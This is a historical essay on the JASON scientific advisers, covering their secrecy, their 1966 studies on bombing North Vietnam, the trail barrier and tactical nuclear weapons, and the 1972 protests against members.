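Jasons had access to information that few other professors could see. Glaser told SESPA that their clearances were so high that "Top Secret" was a low level by comparison. Their access let them check claims that outsiders had to take on trust. Blankenbecler, for example, worked on a system to defend missile silos and then helped write a paper showing how easily an attacker could defeat it.

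Members thought they were most useful on secret subjects. Scientists who do classified research work in small, isolated groups, so they can develop unrealistic ideas, which a Jason with the right clearance could point out. Goldberger added that members' credentials made people take their public opposition to missile defense seriously, even though members could not reveal everything they knew.

But a clearance did not give them access to everything. Ordinary Jasons could not enter some parts of IDA. Once or twice, Blankenbecler tried to start a study of his own, with JASON's full support, but had to give up because he could not find the necessary information. In the mid-1960s, someone asked him to look into whether rainmaking was worth pursuing. After he had read some books on the subject, he was told to stop and keep quiet. He concluded that the military was already seeding clouds to slow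 North Vietnamese supplies.

### What secrecy cost them

Academic scientists normally publish their discoveries and teach them to their students. Finkbeiner found that Dyson and Sidney Drell were among the few Jasons who seemed distressed about keeping secrets, especially from students. She thought Drell wanted his students to start where he had left off, which meant telling them what he knew and where he had gone wrong.

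Secrecy could also hurt other scientists. In the early 1980s Jasons helped develop adaptive optics, which corrects for atmospheric blurring in telescope images, as part of a missile defense program. The government kept the work secret until 1991, when it agreed to release it after lobbying by the astrophysicist Claire Max, herself a Jason. Dyson believed that secrecy had set the field back ten years. Other astronomers were annoyed to learn that the government had kept useful results from them for no good reason.

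Secrecy also made it hard for advisers to object when officials misused their advice. After leaving JASON, Blankenbecler wrote to IDA's president that the government would say its experts had studied a problem and then announce a decision that contradicted their recommendations. He proposed that IDA accept a research contract only if it had the right to correct misrepresentations of its advice. This would have let advisers correct the record without publishing a whole classified report. JASON's steering committee discussed his letter in January 1971, in connection with the possibility of working for Congress, but he never received a reply.

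### Did access change how they thought?

Schwartz believed his summer in Washington had changed his views as well as his knowledge. He heard lectures from generals and from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The organizers encouraged the young physicists to consider any idea costing up to a tenth of the country's economic output. The physicists understood that the military wanted a better infrared detector to find and kill people in a jungle at night, but improving the detector was also an interesting technical problem.

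Schwartz chose something more peaceful and wrote a paper on calming a nuclear crisis. Nobody invited him back. At a Berkeley party in about 1965, a colleague's wife condemned the bombing of Vietnam. Schwartz replied that small wars were better than a nuclear war. She was shocked, but he felt well informed because he had been to Washington and heard from the people who knew. He later considered his remark disgusting and blamed it on that summer.

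The story suggests that access can make people overconfident about matters their secret information does not settle. Schwartz could not judge whether a war in Vietnam made a nuclear war less likely from knowing how a detector worked. But he told Aaserud that he had picked up the outlook mostly from the physicists, just as he had adopted his professors' opinions when he was a student at MIT. He had even found himself imitating Weisskopf's German accent. Admiration for senior colleagues, one of JASON's great attractions, may have influenced him more than anything in the briefings.

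Blankenbecler worried instead that people who advised the government for too long lost touch with the rest of the country. He thought they should advise for a while, return to science and perhaps come back later. By 1987 he did not believe that advisers could change a government from inside, because he thought it mostly hired them to support what it already wanted. His own work on defeating missile defenses is some evidence against this, since he looked for the flaws in a weapon despite his access to secrets. However, he did not know whether anyone senior had read the paper.

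### The critics' explanation

In a chapter called "Why They Do It", SESPA rejected the Jasons' reasons for their work. It argued that the work was not harmless just because officials often ignored JASON's advice, since members still meant them to follow it. It said that Jasons who claimed to restrain the military criticized its methods but not its aims, and that helping the government act on better information also helped it do harm more effectively. In SESPA's view, the Jasons could not plead ignorance either, because they knew more than the public did. It compared defending military work because it did some good elsewhere to joining in police brutality because other policemen were helping old ladies across the street.

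SESPA dismissed these reasons and concluded that the real motive was power. It said Jasons enjoyed the secrecy, the huge budgets, the feeling of making history and the satisfaction of being let in. Some members partly agreed. Goldberger said that working at high levels of government was "very seductive", and Schwartz remembered the excitement of being close to important people. But Schwartz's account is not independent support for SESPA's booklet, because he helped produce it and it quotes him on his summer at IDA.

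A more basic problem is that SESPA's argument shows at most that the Jasons' reasons were bad, and people often act on bad reasons. A physicist might sincerely believe that he was restraining the Pentagon and be wrong. SESPA had also asked members to defend their work, so it heard more about national security than about friends or money.

The early Jasons were willing to spend a summer working near important decisions, but most of them did not want to leave physics. Power was probably not the main attraction, since more of them might then have wanted full-time posts. Wheeler and Goldberger had both turned down the chance to run a large new defense laboratory, which would have given them a budget and a staff.

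### Those who refused or left

Some scientists rejected weapons work altogether. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener declined to join the wartime bomb project, though he did other military research. After Hiroshima he wrote that he could not publish without making his work available to "the strongest hands", and that he did not like the people who held power. He felt he had no control over what they did with his work. The first Jasons shared some of his fear, but they hoped to influence the people in power from inside the government.

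Blankenbecler left because of Vietnam. As a boy during the Nuremberg trials, he had believed the American judges who said that citizens must not support a government doing serious evil. He stopped coming in about 1967, though he would have liked to go on contributing. He did not write a letter of resignation, because he thought it would be dishonorable and he did not want publicity. At least two years later, IDA's president wrote to say he was sorry to hear that Blankenbecler had resigned, which is how Blankenbecler learned that he had still been a member. When later asked to rejoin, he refused.

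Aaserud found seven other resignations in the steering committee's minutes from 1967 to 1973, though not all were protests. Blankenbecler thought one man who left in 1968 had just lost interest, and Sam Treiman, who seems to have resigned in 1972, later came back. The minutes also omit people who drifted away. Glaser stopped taking part after 1966, when he felt the government had used the scientists' technical skills without listening to them. He never formally resigned, because he wanted to keep his clearance in case he returned to government work.

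## What did JASON advise on the Vietnam War?

JASON produced more than forty reports in 1965 and 1966. Bridger finds that most were about nuclear weapons and missile defense, and that only six were clearly connected to Vietnam. But Kenneth Watson, one of JASON's founders, remembered the war as a predominant part of its work. Three studies that began in 1966 later drew far more attention than the rest.

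Two groups of scientists took up the subject that spring. At Harvard and MIT, Kistiakowsky, Zacharias, Wiesner and others were looking for ways to scale down the war. On the West Coast, William Nierenberg, a Jason, was organizing a panel on how to interrupt traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos that North Vietnam used to send men and supplies south. The two groups worked together in a pair of two-week sessions at Dana Hall, a private school near Boston. IDA, JASON's host, organized the sessions. The Harvard and MIT group became known as "Jason East".

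Seymour Deitchman, an IDA physicist who had just run counterinsurgency research at the Pentagon for two years, gave the scientists technical support. In *An Insider's Account*, he recalls that the Jasons were troubled by the seemingly endless bombing of North Vietnam and asked McNamara whether he would welcome their help. He warns that he wrote the account almost 40 years later.

### The bombing of North Vietnam

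The bombing campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, began in early 1965. McNamara increased it in steps, hoping that North Vietnam would negotiate before the damage became too great. Officials also had other aims. The Naval History and Heritage Command lists five, including reducing infiltration and raising morale in South Vietnam, and notes that the public aim sometimes differed from the private one.

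The study focused on whether bombing reduced North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. Carl Kaysen and the chemist E. Bright Wilson, both of Harvard, supervised it. The group reviewed what the armed services and intelligence agencies had already written and collected no data of its own. Its report, dated 29 August 1966, concluded that the bombing had had "no measurable effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war. Aid from China and the Soviet Union had made up for the damage, and infiltration had accelerated. Heavier bombing was unlikely to help, because North Vietnam had little industry to destroy and was good at repairing roads and finding new routes.

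The scientists also criticized how officials had made their forecasts. Analysts counted damaged targets but had no method for estimating from those counts how the bombing affected the war. Planners had ignored historical evidence that attacking a society tends to strengthen support for its government. The scientists saw no firm basis for believing that any level of bombing would work. Bridger points out that very little of this was technical. Much of the report's case rested on history and common sense, which was unusual for a group that avoided social science.

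Deitchman contributed a short paper on attrition, the strategy of killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, started most of the fighting, so they could keep their losses from exceeding the number of new recruits. John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense who helped McNamara plan the war, was unhappy that the data were too poor to show whether the strategy was working. According to Deitchman, McNaughton saw this as a failure of the study rather than a reason to rethink the strategy.

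Robert Ginsburgh, who worked for the Joint Chiefs and on the National Security Council staff, objected that someone could say North Vietnam's will was undiminished right up to the moment its leaders gave in. He was right that the scientists could not rule out a sudden collapse. But supporters of the bombing, who were asking for more aircraft, could also keep claiming that the next increase would succeed.

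A later Senate report described the study as a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara. The bombing nevertheless continued, and the tonnage rose from 63,000 in 1965 to 226,000 in 1967. McNamara then asked for another assessment, which filled four volumes and was finished around the end of 1967. It went further than the first report, finding that foreign aid had more than covered the cost of the damage and that North Vietnam was now a stronger military power than before. By then McNamara was leaving office. Johnson did not cut back the bombing until the end of March 1968, two months after the Tet offensive had shaken support for the war.

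### The barrier

A barrier on the trails might stop the supplies if bombing the North could not. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had already suggested one to McNaughton. Deitchman says that he and five Jasons worked out the basic scheme in one afternoon at the school. The full report, dated August 1966, described two overlapping systems.

The first was meant to stop soldiers on foot. Aircraft would scatter mines over a strip of perhaps 500 square kilometers. The strip would be several kilometers deep, compared with 100 to 200 meters for an ordinary minefield. Small "Gravel" mines would blow off the foot of anyone who stepped on them. Others, the size of an aspirin, would only make a noise for acoustic sensors to pick up. Patrol planes would monitor the sensors and call in strikes with cluster bombs, each containing about 600 bomblets filled with steel pellets. The scientists chose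 cluster bombs because they covered a wide area, so small errors in locating people would not matter much.

The second system, against trucks, would place acoustic sensors about every mile along the roads and use the same cluster bombs. Aircraft would also drop mines on the roads every evening, and the mines would later become harmless.

The minefields would need reseeding every 30 days. The deadliest parts would have 50,000 Gravel mines per square kilometer, and covering the whole strip at that density would take 25 million mines a month. The scientists thought the barrier could be working within about a year and estimated that it would cost roughly $800 million a year to operate, not counting aircraft or aircraft losses. The *Washington Post* printed the first detailed description of the barrier in September 1967. In 1971, newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's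 secret history of the war, which revealed JASON's part in the barrier and summarized the report's conclusions.

The scientists estimated that a small group on foot would have almost no chance of getting through. The sensors would detect nearly everything moving on roads and well-used trails, and the strikes would destroy about 30 percent of it. These estimates assumed that the North Vietnamese took no countermeasures, though a separate section listed some they might well take, such as moving the sensors, using decoys, or firing into the minefield to set off false alarms.

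Ginsburgh, who favored the bombing, complained that JASON had been much harder on it than on the barrier. His complaint had some merit, because the scientists had criticized Pentagon planners for ignoring North Vietnam's ability to adapt and then left it out of their own numbers. They seem to have been franker in conversation. Deitchman recalls telling McNamara that the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success.

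Kistiakowsky recommended more study first, but McNamara approved the barrier in September 1966, after a meeting at Zacharias's summer house on Cape Cod. He put Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge of the project, which was given the deliberately dull name Defense Communications Planning Group. Kistiakowsky agreed to be Starbird's senior adviser only after McNamara assured him that he would try to use the barrier to end the bombing if it worked.

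General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, suspected that this was what the scientists wanted and called it "completely unrealistic thinking". He also thought the barrier would take resources from his other operations. Military laboratories and large contractors developed the sensors, and many of the engineers came from MITRE, which later became JASON's host. By September 1967 the plan combined the sensors and aircraft with a line of barbed wire, mines and fortifications just south of the border between North and South Vietnam.

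### What the barrier did

Garwin explained years later that the scientists wanted to deter people from using the trails. He said that if the strikes were good enough, nobody would come, and nobody would get hurt. But McNamara would not reduce the bombing until the barrier was shown to work, so the barrier was used in addition to the bombing. In the fall of 1967 most of Starbird's scientific advisers discussed resigning together. Kistiakowsky resigned in January 1968, telling McNamara that under existing policy the project would tend to expand the war. He urged the others to follow their own consciences, and most of them stayed. They took some hope from Johnson's announcement in March that he would not run again.

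The sensors had their clearest success that winter at Khe Sanh, a Marine base under siege near the Laotian border. The base's artillery officer had talked to the Jasons in California in 1966 and knew how to use the sensors to find North Vietnamese troops and direct fire at them. Deitchman thinks their use was very important in ending the siege, although he is judging a system he helped to design. Helping gunners choose targets in a battle was also far from the sensors' original purpose.

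The air force ran the sensors in Laos into the early 1970s under the name Igloo White. Its counts of destroyed trucks were disputed, and North Vietnam still moved enough men and equipment to mount a major offensive with tanks in 1972. Science for the People (1972) accused the Pentagon of turning JASON's outline into an "automated battlefield" that let it continue the war with fewer American casualties. The critics and Kistiakowsky agreed that a system meant to replace bombing had made more bombing possible.

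### Was it JASON's barrier?

Dyson later said that the barrier was the work of Jason East, not JASON itself. He had reason to care about the distinction, because he had refused an invitation to join the project. He thought that defending a frontier was morally better than devastating a country, but that a defensive strategy could not put right a war that was wrong from the beginning.

Some of the evidence supports him. The idea came from a law professor, and the contacts with McNamara went through Kistiakowsky and Zacharias, who led the eastern group. But the design was largely JASON's. Deitchman names three of the five Jasons who worked with him on the first scheme: Fredrik Zachariasen, George Zweig and Henry Kendall. IDA issued the final report as a JASON study, by Deitchman, Gell-Mann, Nierenberg and about a dozen others. Kistiakowsky recruited advisers for Starbird from what he called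 "Jason West". In 1967 two more Jasons, Val Fitch and Leon Lederman, wrote a JASON report on mines for the barrier.

Physics Today referred in 1972 to a study group "under Jason auspices", which is roughly accurate. Dyson's distinction fits the bombing study better, because two Harvard professors supervised that study and one of them, Kaysen, belonged to the eastern group.

### Nuclear weapons

The third study came about because Dyson heard a senior official suggest at a meeting in 1966 that it might be a good idea "to throw in a nuke now and then" to keep the other side guessing. The remark horrified him and three other Jasons, the physicists Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright and the chemist Robert Gomer. They decided that the best way to have any influence was to write a professional study of what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons in the war.

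Deitchman had heard similar talk from military planners, who wanted to close the Mu Gia Pass, a road cut into a steep hillside between North Vietnam and Laos, but could not keep it shut with ordinary bombs. He is not sure whether McNamara or McNaughton also raised the question, but he says that JASON chose its own topics and that McNamara would have agreed to this one.

In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only military targets inside the war zone and assumed that the United States would try to avoid killing civilians. The four men put a total of three months' work into the study and called it "only a beginning". They went through the possible targets one by one and examined war games that RAND and another research organization had played.

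Bridges and airfields were good targets for nuclear weapons. Troops were poor targets because the main difficulty was finding them rather than killing them. In one exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over military targets without spotting any. Nuclear weapons could block forest trails by knocking down trees, but "a tree can only be blown down once", and the JASON scientists guessed that 50,000 men could reopen many of the trails in a month or two.

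They also calculated whether radioactive fallout could close a border:

- Suppose a man crossing on foot is to receive 40 rem, a dose he could take twice without noticeable effects. Two weeks after the explosions, this requires one megaton of fission yield for every 20 miles of front.
- A 100-mile front therefore needs five megatons every two weeks, or 130 megatons a year.
- People living 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem in each two-week period. If the wind blew toward them half the time, they would receive about 400 rem in a year.

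A barrier too weak to stop a determined soldier would thus threaten the lives of everyone within 200 miles.

Replacing Rolling Thunder with nuclear strikes was no more attractive. A RAND study had found that one tactical nuclear weapon was equivalent to about twelve ordinary sorties. The air force had flown more than 28,000 sorties in a year that included a 37-day pause, so the JASON paper estimated that about 3,000 nuclear weapons would be needed each year. Even then, porters and bicycles would get through. Tactical nuclear weapons had looked better in the war games because the games lasted only days or weeks and had large armies moving in the open.

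The study then considered what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave nuclear weapons to the other side. American forces were concentrated in 14 bases with about 70 target areas, and guerrillas could already get close to most of them on foot. About 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each, somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, would essentially annihilate the American ability to fight in Vietnam. Guerrillas elsewhere might then want such weapons too, and a few weapons could disable the Panama Canal. Wright later summarized the finding by saying that nuclear weapons would be of little use against a dispersed enemy and a "disaster if copied by the opponent".

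The Defense Department released the study in 2002, with deletions, four years after the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, requested it. It became public in March 2003.

### Did the nuclear study change anyone's mind?

Deitchman believes the report had the desired effect. He heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons after he returned to the Pentagon in the fall of 1966. Bridger doubts his timing because the report is dated March 1967, but the Jasons could have given briefings on a draft. The latest dated source in the released text is from August 1966, so most of the work was probably done by then.

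A more serious problem is that talk of using nuclear weapons continued. In February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked that planners look at nuclear options in case Khe Sanh was about to fall. Deitchman himself cannot remember whether anyone discussed the nuclear study when the scientists met McNamara, who mostly asked about the barrier.

Gordon MacDonald, a Jason who was then IDA's executive vice president, made a much stronger claim. He said in the 1990s that the study's grim picture had a major effect on both Johnson and McNamara and was central to the disagreement with the Joint Chiefs that led to McNamara's resignation. This is hard to believe. In 2002 McNamara did not remember the report or any briefing on it, though he said there might have been one. Harold Brown, who had been director of defense research until about that time, was sure he would have remembered being briefed.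 MacDonald may have been thinking of the bombing study, which did matter in McNamara's dispute with the Chiefs.

There may have been few officials to persuade. The VVA Veteran quotes Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, as writing that "we never seriously considered" nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* says the study concluded that their use offered "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost", but in the report itself those words describe what most experts and the public already thought. The scientists set out to test this opinion and confirmed it. At most, they probably gave better arguments to officials who already agreed with them. Dyson claimed no more than that, and he had no way of knowing whether anybody had read the report.

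### What Weinberg admitted

The authors wrote that they wanted to avoid "political and moral judgments". Weinberg later explained that ethical arguments would have cast doubt on their impartiality. He maintained that the analysis was honest but admitted that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". He would not have helped write the report if he had expected different conclusions, for the same ethical reasons that it left out.

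This does not make the analysis wrong. Anyone can redo the fallout calculation, and the authors labeled their guesses as guesses. Weinberg's ethics determined which study he would work on. Kistiakowsky was willing to go further and let his politics affect what officials heard about the evidence. In a July 1967 memo about the barrier, he wrote that somebody would have to assert convincingly that it "will work without really knowing that this is so", because ending the bombing could not wait.

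Still, it would have helped a reader at the Pentagon to know Weinberg's motive. He would not have written a report if he had expected nuclear weapons to be effective, so the opposition of four eminent scientists was weaker evidence than it looked. An official who knew this might have asked someone with the opposite view to check the assumptions. The most frightening part of the report depended on the assumption that the Soviet Union might supply nuclear weapons to guerrillas, a judgment about Soviet politics on which physicists had no special authority.

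Leaving out the ethics also made the case against nuclear weapons depend on the military facts of 1966. In June 1968 Westmoreland's science adviser, the chemist William McMillan, told a reporter that he would not recommend them "on a scientific basis" because they did not suit the kind of war being fought, but that he could imagine circumstances in which they might be used. The military argument does not rule that out. If American forces had found a reliable way to locate troops in the jungle, part of the report's case would no longer have held, but Weinberg would presumably have objected just as strongly.

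## What did the protesters of 1972 accuse JASON of, and how did members answer?

JASON had already drawn some public attention when the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Students had protested at Princeton in 1967 against IDA, its host. In 1970 an antiwar student group published secret minutes of a JASON seminar on fighting insurgents in Thailand, and other activists printed a list of 43 members. But nobody could dismiss the Pentagon Papers as propaganda, because they were the Pentagon's own history of the war. They quoted at length from the barrier's design, including the number of bombs it would need each month, and from the scientists' criticism of the bombing. Over the next two years, JASON's critics and defenders both relied largely on the same ten pages of that history.

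### The occupation at Columbia

Five Columbia University physicists were Jasons: Norman Christ, Henry Foley, Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Malvin Ruderman. From March 1972, SESPA's New York group picketed the physics building every Wednesday. On 24 April, SESPA members, Columbia students, and professors from twenty nearby colleges began a four-day occupation of the building. The organizers, whose account appears in Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972), described the occupation as nonviolent civil disobedience. They wanted to appeal to the Jasons' consciences and did not ask Columbia to fire anyone.

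Foley and Ruderman defended JASON in a full-page advertisement in the student newspaper on 28 April. The protesters picketed Ruderman's apartment building in June and held a 24-hour vigil at Foley's home in August. Foley told Physics Today that he received a couple of poison-pen letters as a result and that the campaign was trying to make the members resign.

### Paris and Corsica

Murray Gell-Mann went to the Collège de France in Paris in June 1972 to lecture on quarks. A group of scientists from the nearby Orsay campus, the Collectif Intersyndical Universitaire d'Orsay, wanted to ask him about JASON instead. They asked how he could worry about highways spoiling the American countryside but not about some 20 million bomb craters in Vietnam. By their account, he answered every question with "I am not free to answer."

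Accounts of his departure differ. A *Le Monde* report, reprinted in *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation* (Weinrub, 1972), said that he left the hall on 13 June after 19 minutes and spoke to a much smaller audience in another room. Physics Today reported that he gave his lecture that day and that administrators escorted him to the street the next day. The Orsay group said that scientists had thrown him out, and dated this 13 June in a leaflet and 14 June on a poster. He most likely managed to lecture on the first day but not on the second.

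Sidney Drell, on sabbatical from Stanford, had similar trouble in Rome in early July. He talked about JASON for ten minutes, then the demonstrators left and he began his physics lecture. A larger group came back with a bullhorn fifteen minutes later, and he gathered his papers and left.

Later that month Drell was due to teach at a summer school in Cargèse, Corsica. Twenty of the roughly thirty students signed a declaration against scientists' participation in JASON. Before his first lecture, on 24 July, a few of them wrote on the blackboards that they would not let him speak about "pure" physics until he denounced his part in JASON and condemned American war crimes. Drell refused, but offered to discuss JASON any time after the lecture. He asked those who wanted to hear the lecture to stand up, and only about five did. The director gave the students until noon the next day to find a solution,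 then closed the school a week early.

The students complained that the director had ended the school in an authoritarian way. But Drell had agreed to talk about JASON. He objected to having to do so before he could lecture, and to having to reach the conclusion the protesters considered right.

### Varenna, Trieste and CERN

In August, about sixty participants in a summer school at Varenna, in northern Italy, signed a statement condemning colleagues who had willingly taken part in the war. The signers included the presidents of the European and Italian physical societies. When activists took the statement to a physics conference near Chicago in September, only 21 of the more than 700 participants signed it, and most of those who signed were Europeans.

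Weinrub suspected that the Americans were afraid to criticize the JASON elite or were advising the military themselves. They probably didn't support the war. In a survey that Physics Today reported that October, 67 percent of physicists at American universities opposed the government's Vietnam policy, as did 81 percent of the most productive physicists at elite universities. Many of them may have opposed the war without wanting to condemn colleagues for advising the government.

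The largest confrontation was in September, at a symposium for Paul Dirac's seventieth birthday that NATO co-sponsored at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste. About 300 people denounced five Jasons there as war criminals: Elliott Montroll, Charles Townes, Steven Weinberg, John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner. According to Science for the People, only Wigner replied, saying that he took the accusations as compliments. Protesters occupied the university's main lecture hall and later clashed with police when the organizers tried to use another building.

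Ienna and Turchetti write in *JASON in Europe* (2023) that the symposium could not take place. But SESPA, citing *Le Monde*, said the organizers moved it to a suburb, where 100 riot police kept the protesters out. At least part of it probably went ahead, because one protester mentioned that all the participants had received a letter from Hans Bethe defending JASON.

The French physicist Alfred Kastler asked the Orsay group whether it would also oppose a meeting with Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb. It was a good question, but Sakharov had since begun to campaign publicly for arms control, which is close to what the protesters wanted the Jasons to do.

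CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, avoided a public protest. Hof, Ienna and Turchetti found in *The Protest that Never Was* that its managers postponed Gell-Mann's lectures and hushed up a staff petition against the use of science-based weapons in Vietnam. Staff rules dating from 1955 barred public political statements that might harm CERN and required the director-general's approval for political activity. Managers had used these rules against an antiapartheid campaign in 1964. Hof and colleagues think the managers wanted to protect CERN's relations with Switzerland, the governments that funded it, and its American and Soviet partners. Drell still took part in a debate about JASON at CERN shortly after the school at Cargèse closed.

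### The charge of complicity

Physics Today published the fullest exchange between the two sides, *Protestors vs Jason*, in April 1973. Six physicists from Italian and French universities, including Marcello Cini and Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond, complained that Jasons discussed Vietnam as if it were a technical problem and never mentioned the people who had died. The barrier design called for 10,000 cluster bombs a month, each containing about 600 bomblets, or about six million bomblets a month.

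The six also rejected the usual defenses of JASON. They wrote that its work on arms control had done nothing for the Vietnamese. They also dismissed members' private opposition to the war, because when the Pentagon asked for military ideas, JASON supplied the barrier instead of urging the Pentagon to stop fighting. To the argument that members had influence from inside, they replied that the United States had dropped more than 7.5 million tons of munitions on Indochina by August 1972. They compared the Jasons to French collaborators who said after the war that they had helped to save some Jews.

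Cini had studied American weapons in North Vietnam in 1967 for the Russell Tribunal, the philosopher Bertrand Russell's unofficial inquiry into war crimes. He and his colleagues concluded that fragmentation bombs were mainly for killing civilians, since they could not destroy concrete or steel. This does not follow, because such bombs also kill soldiers in the open. The Orsay group went further and accused Gell-Mann of studying how to kill as many civilians as possible, but the scientists had put the part of the barrier meant for people on foot in an area they described as "virtually unpopulated". The critics had a stronger case when they said that JASON had recommended an enormous number of antipersonnel weapons and could not control where the military used them.

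The protesters were also careless about whom they accused. The Orsay group's poster named all 43 people on the 1970 list as direct participants in a "war of genocide". They included Richard Blankenbecler, who had stopped attending because of the war, and Freeman Dyson, who had refused to work on the barrier. Before the Trieste meeting, protesters also claimed that JASON had advised on plastic fragmentation bombs, which Bethe denied. Daniel Schiff, an Orsay physicist, replied that this was like distinguishing between chemists who had recommended different gases for the Nazi gas chambers. He had a point, because steel pellets were no more humane than plastic ones, but the protesters should still have got their facts right before accusing people of war crimes by name.

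### Secrecy, prestige and accountability

The Columbia protesters argued that secret work had no place in a university. They had obtained letters between the university and the army. One from 1965 showed that Columbia was keeping a confidential army document in its Low Memorial Library. In another, from 1964, an army research office asked the physics department for help and said it might help the university find money in return. The letters are good evidence of a close relationship between Columbia and the army, but they reveal little about JASON, whose main sponsor was ARPA.

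SESPA's Berkeley group made a broader argument in *Science Against the People*, its booklet of December 1972, that students could not judge what a professor taught them without knowing who else was paying him. This is a reasonable concern about a lecture on missile defense but hardly applies to one on quarks. When Townes warned that publishing a summary of his interview could damage academic freedom, SESPA replied that academic freedom was supposed to protect unpopular scholars from the establishment, and that Townes was using it to keep the establishment's secrets.

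The protesters also thought that Jasons were lending the Pentagon the good name of science. The minutes of the Thailand seminar provide some evidence for this. Gell-Mann said there that JASON's prestige would make social scientists "available to necessary tasks". In their advertisement, Foley and Ruderman had argued that military research would go on without JASON. The Columbia group answered that the government considered academic scientists indispensable, so these scientists could put real pressure on it by refusing to cooperate.

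SESPA's strongest argument was about accountability. Several Jasons had said that they let their own consciences decide whether to continue. SESPA considered this arrogant when the results meant life or death for other people, and wanted advisers to answer to other scientists, to the universities and to the public. It left how they would do so for wider discussion. The limited circulation of the 1966 report weakens one possible defense of JASON, that advisers answer to officials and officials answer to voters. Only McNamara, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Johnson's national security adviser received the report. Without a leak, voters would not have known that McNamara had received such advice, or that the bombing had continued in spite of it.

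### How the Jasons replied

This account of Foley and Ruderman's advertisement relies mainly on their opponents' rebuttal. Foley and Ruderman maintained that members chose their own problems, worked as individuals and had studied the war only in 1966. The last claim was wrong. IDA's own annual reports mentioned further work related to Vietnam in 1967, and Lederman, their colleague at Columbia, coauthored that year's report on mines for the barrier. The protesters were also wrong to say that McNamara had ordered the 1966 study. He formally requested it only after the scientists had approached him.

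Physics Today invited Dyson, Drell and Gell-Mann to answer the six Europeans, and printed replies from Dyson and Drell. Dyson thought the letter deserved "a reasoned answer". He spoke only for himself and defended only his part in the paper on tactical nuclear weapons. He wrote that he could not have done much harm if the paper had no effect, and that if it had some effect, he was proud of having helped to avert a far greater tragedy than the one that had occurred.

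His reasoning works for that paper but would not excuse the designers of the barrier, which the Pentagon built. Readers also had to take his word for it, because the public knew only the paper's title, which could equally have belonged to a plan for nuclear war. According to Ienna and Turchetti, Dyson privately told a French colleague in January 1973 that he opposed the barrier study and considered its aims "illusory". He left this out of his published letter, although it was his best answer to the main charge.

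Drell objected mostly to how the protesters had treated him. He said they had rejected his offers of a discussion and subjected him to a "political inquisition". He thought it set a dangerous precedent when small groups demanded "political and moral purification" before letting someone talk about science. He was right, because the blackboard message at Cargèse required him to denounce JASON first, which left him nothing to discuss.

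He was less convincing when he asked how the six could know his views. He had publicly defended his government work in Berkeley on 2 October 1972, saying that the country needed critics inside the government as well as outside and mentioning the arms control talks with the Soviet Union. He would not tell SESPA what he worked on. One of the questioners was apparently Charles Schwartz, who told Aaserud (*Charles Schwartz*, 1987) that Drell had given him his first job at Stanford.

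Other Jasons replied by letter. The astronomer Edwin Salpeter wrote that working with the military was always a dilemma for a scientist devoted to peace, but that JASON had hoped to prevent nuclear war. Marvin Goldberger blamed the military for using the barrier alongside the bombing when the scientists had meant it to replace the bombing. Bethe asked for a factual discussion and urged the critics to distinguish among the Jasons. He described Wheeler and Wigner as "far right", unlike the younger physicists who had worked on the barrier.

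### Whether to advise, stay or speak

Much of the argument was confused because both sides treated three decisions as one. A scientist has to decide whether to advise the military at all, whether to stay when officials misuse the advice, and whether to speak about it publicly.

The two sides disagreed about whether to advise at all mainly because they saw the United States differently. SESPA saw the American military as the world's leading force for destruction and thought better advice could only make it more dangerous. Goldberger thought the country unfortunately needed a military and should have impartial experts to oppose its worst ideas. The nuclear study is a good example of this.

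Both sides gave conflicting accounts of how much influence JASON had. Its members took credit for restraining the Pentagon, but called their influence tiny when asked about weapons they had failed to stop. Their critics said JASON was essential to the electronic battlefield, but also that its influence on policy was illusory. The critics' two claims can be reconciled if the Pentagon used the advice that gave it new weapons and ignored the advice to stop. This is roughly what happened in 1966, when McNamara approved the barrier and the bombing continued.

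The critics were probably wrong that nobody in JASON had urged the Pentagon to end the war. Harold Lewis, who became chairman in 1966, recalled twenty years later that members had told him to take this message as high in the Defense Department as he could. He reached an official one level below the secretary. If his memory was accurate, JASON broke its own rule against giving policy advice, to no visible effect. But the outsiders had little more effect. Ienna and Turchetti credit the Russell Tribunal with strengthening European opposition to the war, yet the bombing went on for years after its verdict.

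The Jasons' weakest defense was of their decision to stay on as advisers. Goldberger could fairly say that the military had misused the barrier, but the project's scientific advisers knew this by the fall of 1967, and most of them carried on. Garwin was still on its advisory committee in 1970. There is no sign that staying ended the bombing any sooner. Leaving did not achieve much either. Kistiakowsky and the few others who resigned avoided open activism, as Bridger notes, so the public learned nothing from their departure.

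The protesters wanted members to follow Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, and publish the "Jason Papers", which would have meant breaking the law. Members could more safely have argued against the bombing using public information, as Bethe and Garwin had done with missile defense. Several opposed the war publicly as private citizens. Secrecy rules may have kept Gell-Mann from describing his work, but they did not prevent him from saying what he thought of bombing North Vietnam's dikes.

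### What the protests changed

The campaign affected members' families most directly. In October 1972 Lewis refused to help SESPA update its list of JASON members, because one family had received anonymous calls threatening its children's lives. SESPA answered that it did not advocate threats, but found it "absurd" to compare the calls with the killing of millions of people in Asia. Lewis had told SESPA that the correct names on its old list did not greatly outnumber the wrong ones. SESPA removed only four names and printed about 40, so by his account it was still exposing people who were not Jasons.

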